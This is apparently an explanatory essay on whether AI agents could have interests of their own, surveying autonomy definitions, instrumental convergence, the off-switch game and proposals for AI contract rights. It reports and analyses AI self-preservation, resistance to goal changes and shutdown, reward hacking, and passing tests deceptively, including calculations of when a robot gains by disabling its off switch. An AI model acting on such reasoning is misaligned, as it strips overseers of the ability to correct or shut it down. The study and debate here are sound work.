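# Machines with their own interests: how they would differ from tools, and why they are hard to build

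## What tools, agents and interests are

A tool is a system that produces a result for a person, who then decides what to do with it. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, adjusting them in response to the results. People now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both forms. A chatbot that drafts a letter is a tool, while a program is an agent if it responds to a request to repair software by editing the files, running the tests and trying again when they fail.

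Calling a system a tool or an agent doesn't settle whether it has interests. A system has an interest of its own when it pursues something across situations and instructions because the outcome matters *to* it or *for* it. A missed meal matters to a hungry dog because the dog feels the hunger, while a drought matters for a tree whether or not trees feel anything.

A machine that is very good at a task and keeps going until the task is done does not necessarily want anything. It is natural to assume that it does, because skill, persistence and interests usually occur together in animals. A wolf hunts well, keeps hunting through a bad week, and will starve if it stops.

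### From thermostat to dog

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room cools below that temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It is autonomous in a thin sense, because it acts without step-by-step human direction. But it only compares the room's temperature with the setting. It does not plan, which would mean choosing actions by working out what sequences of them would lead to. If someone turns the dial down to 15, the thermostat keeps the room at 15, and nothing in it works to restore the setting to 20.

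A route finder is nearly the reverse case. It compares long sequences of roads and plans the whole journey before the car moves, but it doesn't carry out the plan. The traveller drives and can ignore the advice. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has called this way of working "tool mode".

A chess engine has the goal of winning in roughly the way a corkscrew has the purpose of opening bottles. It may seem to hold its goal more firmly than the thermostat does, because it searches many moves ahead and no user can talk it out of trying to win. But its programmers wrote that goal into it, and its search covers only positions on the board. If someone switches it off one move before checkmate, its calculations do not include that as a loss.

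Coding agents plan over much longer stretches of real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but still fail three quarters of the complex jobs that involve inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The user supplies the agent's goal and can replace it partway through the work.

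No one programmed a dog's hunger. An owner can teach the dog to wait beside a full bowl, but the training relies on things the dog already wants, and the command competes with the hunger for as long as the dog obeys.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who acts? | How far ahead does it plan? | Does it keep the goal when instructions change? | Is anything at stake for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder | The thermostat | Not at all | No | No |
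| Route finder | The traveller | The traveller | The whole journey | No | No |
| Chess engine | Its programmers | The engine picks moves; a person or program plays them | Many moves, within the game | Yes, but only because it can take no other | No |
| Coding agent | The user, within limits from the developer | The agent | Hours of work, with revisions | Normally no | Disputed |
| Dog | Nobody; hunger and fear arise in the dog | The dog | Usually not far | Often | Yes: food, injury, its life |

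The planning column doesn't predict the last column, since the chess engine looks much further ahead than the dog but has nothing to lose. The column on changed instructions doesn't predict it well either. The engine and the dog both get a "yes" there, the engine because it is rigid and the dog because it has needs that no instruction gave it.

The coding agent's last entry is the hard one. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a language model suffers no material consequences when taxes rise or employment disappears. This rules out ordinary human stakes, but not stranger ones, such as staying in operation or avoiding retraining. Knowing how developers make an agent helps show where such stakes could come from.

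### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the writing. To produce text, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. At this stage, the model will continue any text it is given, whether a recipe or a ransom note.

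Next comes reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it is followed by a high score, called the reward. The model attempts a task many times. A person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The method is attractive because, as Neuman notes of early work on it, developers can train behaviour they would struggle to specify in advance. The reward is a number used in training, and the model does not save it up or spend it. People disagree about whether training on rewards can still leave a model with a lasting tendency to seek certain outcomes.

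The model becomes an agent when it is placed in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold OpenAI uses for Codex, its coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, a description of the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
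2. The model predicts a continuation. This is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example a command that prints the README.
3. If it is a tool request, the scaffold (and not the model) runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request. Control then goes back to the user.

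In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with that complaint at the end of the prompt. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives much the same account. It uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which programmers fix the path in advance. It also says that developers commonly add a further stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

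Codex sends the entire conversation to the model again at every step, and when the conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a condensed version. The agent therefore keeps track of what it is doing largely through a record outside the model, which bears on the question of whether it has interests.

An agent's persistence can also come from the software around it. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex a command for setting a standing goal, which keeps the agent looping until it judges the goal complete or its token budget runs out. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, found that this relies mainly on two prompts that the software automatically inserts at the end of a turn. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends the feature to people who catch themselves typing "keep going" after every turn, and lists commands for pausing, resuming and clearing the goal. Anthropic's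 coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature in which a model checks after each turn whether the user's condition holds, and another turn begins if it does not.

These are given goals, meaning goals that a user or developer sets and can replace. An agent may work towards one for hours, through one failed test after another, and a two-word command removes it. Anyone watching only the hours of work could easily mistake that for wanting. (Researchers have measures of goal-directedness, but these gauge how fully a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal, which leaves open whose goal it is.)

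This should be only partly reassuring. Clearing a goal changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, so any tendencies that training put in the parameters carry over from one user's task to the next. If a model did have an interest of its own, it would more likely be in the parameters than in the prompt.

### Autonomy as having one's own goals

The idea that real autonomy requires goals of one's own long predates language models. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) observed that most people would call a dog autonomous, and might say the same of a worm, but not of a chess computer, even though it easily beats both at an intellectual task. Unpredictability cannot explain the difference, since on the standard scientific view dogs and computers are both physical mechanisms. The computer does have a goal, which is to win, but Covrigaru and Lindsay proposed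 that it lacks "the right kind of goal".

In their view, autonomy depends on having several top-level goals, some of them homeostatic. A chess program has a single top-level goal and so, they wrote, "a one-track mind". A mother who asks her child to do the dishes sets an achievable goal, which ends when the dishes are done. A butler who tells the maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinet sets a homeostatic goal, which becomes active again whenever the cabinet runs low. They did not think it mattered whether a goal was there from the start or came later. A multiprocessing operating system such as UNIX acquires a new goal every time a user starts a program, and hardly anyone considers UNIX autonomous.

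On this account, autonomy is the ability to choose among several top-level goals. Covrigaru and Lindsay argued that the goals need not be new, because in a deterministic system every goal traces back to the initial structure or to outside input. Current software can therefore come close to meeting their test. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes scheduled wake-up calls that return the agent to a task to check it and move it forward when something changes, which is the same kind of instruction the butler has. An agent with half a dozen such standing tasks and some freedom to choose which to do next would meet a fair part of the 1991 list, even though all its goals would still be other people's.

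*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, a 1995 paper by the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, treats autonomy as a relation, so one always has to ask what or whom the agent is autonomous from. It separates executive autonomy, which is roughly latitude over how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, which concerns whose ends the task serves. Restating the idea in a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), he wrote that a system with "goal autonomy" is self-interested and acts on its own internal motives, while other systems execute orders with some freedom about timing and means. The 1995 paper uses the term "self-interested goal adoption" for how such an agent would take on work for others. It would accept another's goal when doing so served an end it already had, much as an employee files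 reports to earn a salary. The Codex loop requires no such bargain and starts work once the request is in the prompt.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives the most precise definitions, written in Z, a specification language based on elementary set theory. In this framework, everything is an object, which is a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

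The bar for agency here is deliberately very low. A cup that holds someone's coffee is that person's agent for storing coffee, while the same cup standing idle on a table is a mere object. The cup gets its goal from a person, but if everything got its goals from something else, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and they do so from motivations. Greed, for example, specifies no state of affairs to bring about, yet it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. On this scheme, a computer program is an agent because it serves goals, and the programmer, who can change both the program's goals and their own, is an autonomous agent.

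That is close to the distinction between being given goals and having interests of one's own, but their main example shows a difference. They describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, defined as fixing tyres to cars; hunger, defined as keeping its power up; and self-preservation, defined as avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, the robot drops the tyres and generates a goal of recharging, so they conclude that it is autonomous. But its designers would have installed all three motivations, presumably because a robot with a flat battery can't fit tyres. A flat battery is bad for the factory, but it is hard to see how it is bad for the robot. The definition is useful for identifying where a goal arises inside a system, but it doesn't settle whether anything can be bad for the system itself.

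In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) argues that a tool expresses the values and needs of the people who programmed it, whereas a truly autonomous system would have its own. His model of such a system is the organism, which repairs and reproduces itself, so that "its primary output is itself". A machine produces something else, for someone else. By that standard, the tyre robot is still a tool, even though it keeps itself charged.

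Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "autonomy" for two different things, as Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe observed in *Autonomy*. One is independence, the degree to which an agent can reach its goals without help. The other is the ability to generate goals, which the paper treats as all or nothing. A coding agent can work unaided all night without having any aims of its own, and a person can have such aims while depending on others for nearly everything. Companies that advertise an autonomous agent almost always mean independence.

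### The two questions

If a machine had its own interests, what would change for the people who build, use and try to correct it? Could such machines exist, and if so, when?

On the second question, some philosophers hold that wants like ours are a product of natural selection, so machines will lack them as long as people control which systems get copied. Others tie interests to life itself, and say that only something that has to keep itself in existence can have anything at stake. A number of AI researchers disagree with both views and expect wanting to come with long-range planning, at least in the behavioural sense of steering back towards the same outcome whatever obstacles arise. They make no claim about feelings. Others see this as largely a matter of design, and think people could get most of what they want from very capable AI while keeping it a tool.

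## Why a machine with interests would be a different problem from a tool

Tools already do great damage, and people fail to stop them in time. A machine with its own interests could do the same, but it might also have a reason to prevent people from correcting it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, warned that people may stop a machine too late. He was arguing against the belief that people can always interrupt a machine because they made it. Even if they can eventually understand everything the machine does, he argued, this may take them far longer than the machine takes to do it, so they may not know in time that they need to switch it off. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

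None of this requires the machine to want anything, but Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He called slavery cruel and also self-contradictory, because the owner wants the slave to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he imagined a Greek philosopher quietly running the affairs of his duller Roman master. He expected machines to become less obedient as they became more capable. But the Greek's intelligence threatened his master's control because the Greek had purposes of his own, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get them.

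### Faults that resist repair

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks what would follow if a machine did have such purposes. When a plane crashes or a reactor melts down, the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. By contrast, a capable agent whose goals conflicted with those of its makers might look for ways around their attempts to contain it.

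Carlsmith is describing very capable systems that plan using a model of the world good enough to show what they could gain from power over people. Beyond that, he assumes only that they have a final goal, meaning something they pursue for its own sake, and not that they have feelings. The goal could be an interest of the machine's own, or one that people had given it, if training had fixed it so firmly that new instructions no longer replaced it.

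A machine with interests would be harder to test than a tool. Engineers can load a bridge with lorries and learn something about how it will behave in use. But a machine with interests might recognise a test and have something to gain by passing it. It could pass either because it shares its makers' aims or because it expects good behaviour to serve its own aims for the time being, and more tests of the same kind would not show which. Carlsmith considers computer security the closest precedent, since engineers in that field already assume an opponent who studies the defences.

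A machine with interests might also be harder to correct. When a programmer fixes a fault in a tool, the tool does nothing to bring the fault back. An agent with a stake in its old behaviour might treat the fix as an obstacle, and might keep a copy of its earlier self or avoid whatever its makers had learned to look for. Shutdown is the usual last resort because it works whatever the fault is, but only if the machine can't prevent it or has no reason to.

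The damage from a machine with interests may also spread further. Bridges and aircraft became safe through a long series of failures whose damage was mostly local. Carlsmith compares a misaligned agent (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory and gets harder to contain as it spreads. Copies of a faulty program can also cause trouble everywhere at once, but copies of an agent with a common goal might help one another, which copies of a faulty program don't do.

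### Why different goals lead to the same means

All this assumes that the machine would have a reason to resist. The usual argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but can still guess that someone built the structure for a purpose, because pipes and power are useful for making many things.

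The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2008. He argued that advanced systems would show certain "basic drives", tendencies that would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but avoided the word "drive". He pointed out that people file tax returns because not filing brings trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise preserve itself as a means to some other goal, without any drive to survive.

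An agent with a final goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would work for something else, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. Bostrom thought that for software, preserving the goal is more basic than survival, because software can move to another computer or run as several copies, so the goal can continue even if a particular machine stops.

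He made similar arguments for better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might keep seeking resources. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there were 32, and then to verify that check. Each round would bring less benefit than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

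Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent whose goals others could inspect might benefit from making promise-keeping a final goal, because others would then trust its deals. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence. As an example of intelligence losing its use, Bostrom gives the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. And an agent with poor technology or strong rivals may find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort. The thesis therefore applies best to very capable agents with few competitors, and less well to a program that runs for only a few hours.

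### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether a machine with a goal will protect its off switch depends on what it takes that goal to be. In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three moves. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best *for the human*, but it isn't sure what that is.

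Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which case they are in, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision depends on information the robot lacks.

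The picture changes as the robot becomes surer of itself or the human becomes less reliable.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Human's judgement | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% | Always right | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 60% | Wrong one time in ten | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Certain | Always right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain | Wrong one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

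A robot that is uncertain enough can tolerate a fallible human's control over the switch, but if it is certain, the human can only add mistakes. With these payoffs and a human who errs one time in ten, a robot that is more than about 95% sure does better, by its own estimate of the human's good, if it disables the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the robot is certain how the action will turn out, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. They considered disabling the switch sometimes acceptable. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button.

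A machine made very unsure of itself isn't much use, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In the game, the robot also has only one source of information, the human at the switch. If it could learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide.

The result depends on the robot counting the human's good as its own. If the robot instead has an interest of its own, such that the action is worth 10 to it whether or not it is good for the human, an informed human will still block the action four times in ten. Waiting is then worth 6 to the robot on average, while acting is worth 10. The human has made no mistake, and a wiser human would not help, because the human is judging whether the action is good for the human, which isn't what the robot is trying to achieve. Uncertainty would restore the reason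 to wait only if the robot thought the human was a better judge of the robot's interests than the robot itself.

### How far the argument reaches

Bostrom argued for convergence in ordinary prose. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in 2021, in a set of theorems that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out and then attacks. They define the power of a state *s* as

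Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and V\* is the most reward that the agent could collect from there onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(*s*) so that the reward for the current state doesn't count towards power, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite when γ is close to 1. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to do well in future across those reward functions.

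In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. In the right-hand room it can stay in either of two places or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of the places. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among all the states. For most shuffles, going right is at least as good as going left, and going left is at least as good as shutting down. This is because "off" is only one of the lasting states a patient agent can end up in. If there are five, a random shuffle puts the highest reward on "off" only one time in five.

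Thorstad objects that no one shuffles an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make most shuffles of his values favour some crime, but it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can learn little about whether training will produce a machine that prefers states in which it stays on by counting those states.

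He also suggests replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can wander forever but never leave. If we count states as the theorem does, most agents should now choose Dreamland. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If they would instead see that these states are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour from the start.

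A defender of convergence should probably accept the second half of that dilemma and give up the counting. An agent with unfinished work has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, because the work wouldn't get done in either case. This is Bostrom's original argument, and it depends on the agent having a particular kind of goal, not on how many goals are possible. As for the old lady, developers don't shuffle values, but they do reward agents for finishing tasks, which an agent can't do once it has stopped. Training could therefore favour persistence for reasons unrelated to the theorems, though experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

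Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts from a different weakness, which is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. So he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would be likely to choose. In a one-off decision between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, so her desires are as likely to favour leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

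Gallow does, however, find some biases over a series of decisions, including one towards keeping current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly lead her to *a*. Reaching *a* with changed desires counts as a third outcome. If the scores of all three are random and independent, the better of the first two beats the third two times in three, so she will usually keep her desires. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants.

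He also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, and another towards options that lead to more choices later. He warns against reading the second bias as a wish to survive, because it can favour risking death. If the safe option ends the game but surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, more of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

Gallow himself raises the natural objection to his argument, that nobody will draw a machine's desires at random. He says that the dangers call for empirical work on what future systems will want. The objection helps neither side much, since training could make an agent's desires either safer or more dangerous than random ones.

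Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but a planner that chooses among options by scoring them against its current goal will give a low score to changing that goal.

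The objections are strongest against the larger claim that convergence leads to catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% the next year. Thorstad replies that such an argument needs agents that would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Most people want money but would not rob a bank, because they want other things too. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model by then no longer among the best, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

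That answer counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every order literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model can understand a moral objection without being motivated by it, and a strategic system would give the same reply. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in convergence but doubts that it predicts much, since one often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's final goals. He finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but nobody could safely test this on such agents.

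These disputes matter less for the narrower question of correction. A machine would be a new kind of problem even if it didn't seek control of the world, as long as it held some goal firmly, planned ahead, and could see that its makers were about to change the goal. Gallow's result supports this much, at least for simple decisions.

### Bargaining and deterrence

The problems described so far could arise from any stubborn goal, whatever its origin. If a machine had interests, people could also offer it things or threaten to take them away.

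Society already controls many agents that have their own interests. In Carlsmith's example, someone hires a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays him, doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. These methods don't work on a thermostat, because it has no interests. If a user can replace a coding agent's goal with a short command, any real bargain would be with the user, so it wouldn't make sense to offer the agent extra computing time as a reward.

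Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examine what would happen with machines that did have goals to protect. They are writing about AI at least as capable as people, and they explicitly don't require it to be conscious. Under present law such a system would be its developer's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it. Knowing this, the system would have a reason to resist, which would give people a reason to strike harder and sooner. (They cite experiments in which existing models already resist changes to their goals.)

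They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the structure, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

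If the AI stays peaceful, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems grew more capable, and it makes one side better off only at the other's expense. They propose to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations can. A contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other could not be enforced, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But small bargains could work. For example, people might give an AI computing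 power to use for its own ends and get a cancer drug in return.

Suppose that years of such trade add 5 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful. That square of the table becomes 8, 8, so staying peaceful with a peaceful partner is now better than attacking for 4. But fighting is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some confidence that the other will keep the peace. Each side must also have something the other wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at everything might gain by leaving some work to people and spending its own time where its lead was greatest. They don't present contract rights as a complete solution.

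The proposal would be pointless for a tool, and it could be harmful if people mistook a tool for a party with interests. A company could then avoid responsibility by setting its software's goals but having the software sign the contracts.

### What people might owe it

A machine could bargain with people without having any moral claim on them. Reliably steering towards some outcomes and away from others is enough for bargaining. A moral claim seems to also require that things can go well or badly for the machine itself. An animal can have a moral claim without being able to bargain, since people shouldn't starve a dog even though it can't sign a contract.

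If machines did have such claims, the claims would apply to the same procedures that make tools safe. Nobody wrongs a spreadsheet by deleting it or by feeding it false data to see what it does. Shutting down, deceiving or retraining a being with interests would need a justification, as it does with animals and people. There might often be a good justification, but safety engineers would have to weigh harm to the machine, which they can now ignore. Carlsmith thinks the possibility calls for "grave ethical caution" in many kinds of AI development. He adds that he doesn't assume it is always good for humans to keep power, but he wants to avoid humans losing it to systems that have escaped their control.

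Wiener's remark about slavery applies more strongly here than to his own machines. A developer who made a clever servant with interests, then trained it never to act on them, might have solved the safety problem by doing something wrong. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people who worry about AI suffering should also support contract rights for AI systems, partly because nobody knows what would be good for such a system, and one with property could decide that for itself. These rights would help only systems that can manage their own affairs. A machine that could suffer but not bargain would, like a dog, be unable to protect its interests this way.

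### Harms that need no interests

Many of the harms that people fear from AI would not require a machine with its own interests. A person can use a tool to commit fraud or design a weapon, but the interests are then the person's. In Wiener's examples, people specify a machine's purpose badly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that has learned strategy from a war game wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival, because the rules of the game did not reflect what the country wanted.

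Thorstad collects small modern cases from machine learning. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick when it let go, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. A third learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. All three did what training had made likely. The usual fix is to find the error, change the reward or the training examples, and retrain the system.

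Even that repair can fail in a system that wants nothing. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying during the test and start again afterwards. Ofria then varied the test so that the organisms could not easily recognise it. Certain tasks sped up their copying, and they evolved to perform these only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

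## The view that machines want nothing because they did not evolve

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to hide from his test because the ones that hid left more copies of themselves. On one long-standing view, animals evolved hunger, fear and ambition in the same way, so there is no reason to expect them in a machine that did not evolve.

### Intelligence without instincts

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019), by a neuroscientist and an AI researcher, presents this view to general readers. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Primates can easily confuse the two because intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank and have children. But intelligence is an adaptation that "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". It is a means of reaching goals, and in animals those goals come from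 instincts, which natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

They suggest that this might seem more obvious if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Both are good examples of intelligence without much love of power. But elephants evolved too, and they want things, so the comparison can't show that an intelligent creature could have no wants at all. To show that, the argument needs an account of how selection produces wants.

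Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a language model has no drives of the kind natural selection gave animals, and takes its goals from the user's prompt. For example, animals that found poisonous berries bitter spat them out and survived, while others ate them and died. The bitter taste now makes animals reject the berries before the poison can kill them. Heylighen uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for something that stands in for natural selection in this way.

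Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a more detailed version in his November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he revised two months later as *The Resource Frame*. He points out that selection in biology acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or don't, while selection in machine learning acts on parameters, network designs, training procedures and datasets. Developers keep whichever of these do well at the tasks people care about, and they don't score systems for staying in existence.

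An animal that dies young passes nothing on, but when a language model in training predicts the wrong word, the error guides an adjustment that improves the next version. It is also often unclear what would count as the surviving individual in an AI system. One product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and a fleet of machines may share updates drawn from everything that any of them has met, so the knowledge can outlast any single machine. An organism must reproduce, repair itself, stay alive without a break and act in the world. An AI system can do without all four, because people can copy it, update it and leave it idle until they need it.

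The fact that training preserves parameters doesn't by itself show that the resulting systems will want nothing. Natural selection also preserves genes in the long run, not individuals, yet a rabbit feels fear because fear helped its ancestors' genes to spread. Drexler's case therefore depends on his other claim, that training doesn't reward a system for lasting. This is clearly true of a model that learns to predict text, but less certain for an agent that trains on tasks lasting days and loses points whenever something interrupts it.

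Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as though they wanted to survive. They learn from text written by people, who value their lives and often seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns when a situation calls for them. He also accepts that reinforcement learning or some designs could produce a system that holds on to its goals. But he regards such tendencies as products of particular conditions, which developers can change, and contrasts them with an animal's drives, which organise everything else about it. Experiments are needed to show whether retraining reliably removes these tendencies. Until it does, a system that learned to resist shutdown by imitating people may still resist it.

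The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks much of the trouble comes from the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" tied to a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, from those of programs, which are "myopic, narrow, circumscribed, context-dependent targets" with no self behind them.

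Boudry uses the distinction to explain away reports of deceptive AI. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings intends nothing, and neither do its genes. But the genes have something at stake, because they become more or less common depending on whether the markings fool predators. When a deployed language model produces a falsehood, the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the user believes what it said. Boudry therefore calls this only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot's declaration of love is only the appearance of love.

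That seems right for a single conversation but less so for training. If a grader rewards an answer that merely looks correct, the training procedure strengthens whatever produced the answer, so a successful deception shapes the next version of the model. This could create a lasting tendency to mislead graders, though it wouldn't create a survival instinct, because the training doesn't reward survival.

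Boudry also writes that if nobody asks these systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". That is true of a chatbot, but an agent with a standing goal will act without new requests if it runs on a schedule, which a person has to set.

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason about advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but he questions the habit of talking about AI as if it had preferences.

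Boudry quotes a practical answer to such doubts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group says that people inside AI companies talk about their models' motivations because this helps them predict what the models will do. This defence is fair, within limits. A chess player who thinks of an engine as wanting to protect its queen will anticipate its moves better, and goes wrong only by attributing to it things its behaviour doesn't support, such as a dislike of losing.

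### What the argument leaves standing

These arguments are a good answer to someone who expects a machine to resist correction because anything intelligent must have a survival instinct. They don't answer the instrumental argument, which needs no such instinct and which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot could reason this way even if its intelligence serves the goals people set, as Zador and LeCun describe.

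Drexler calls instrumental convergence arguments "correct given their conditions", the main condition being that a system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. He complains that many writers drop this condition and apply the argument to anything sufficiently intelligent. That is a mistake because a system such as a route finder can reason about how to reach a destination without acting to reach it. But whether a machine meets the condition depends on its design, so a machine that didn't evolve can still meet it.

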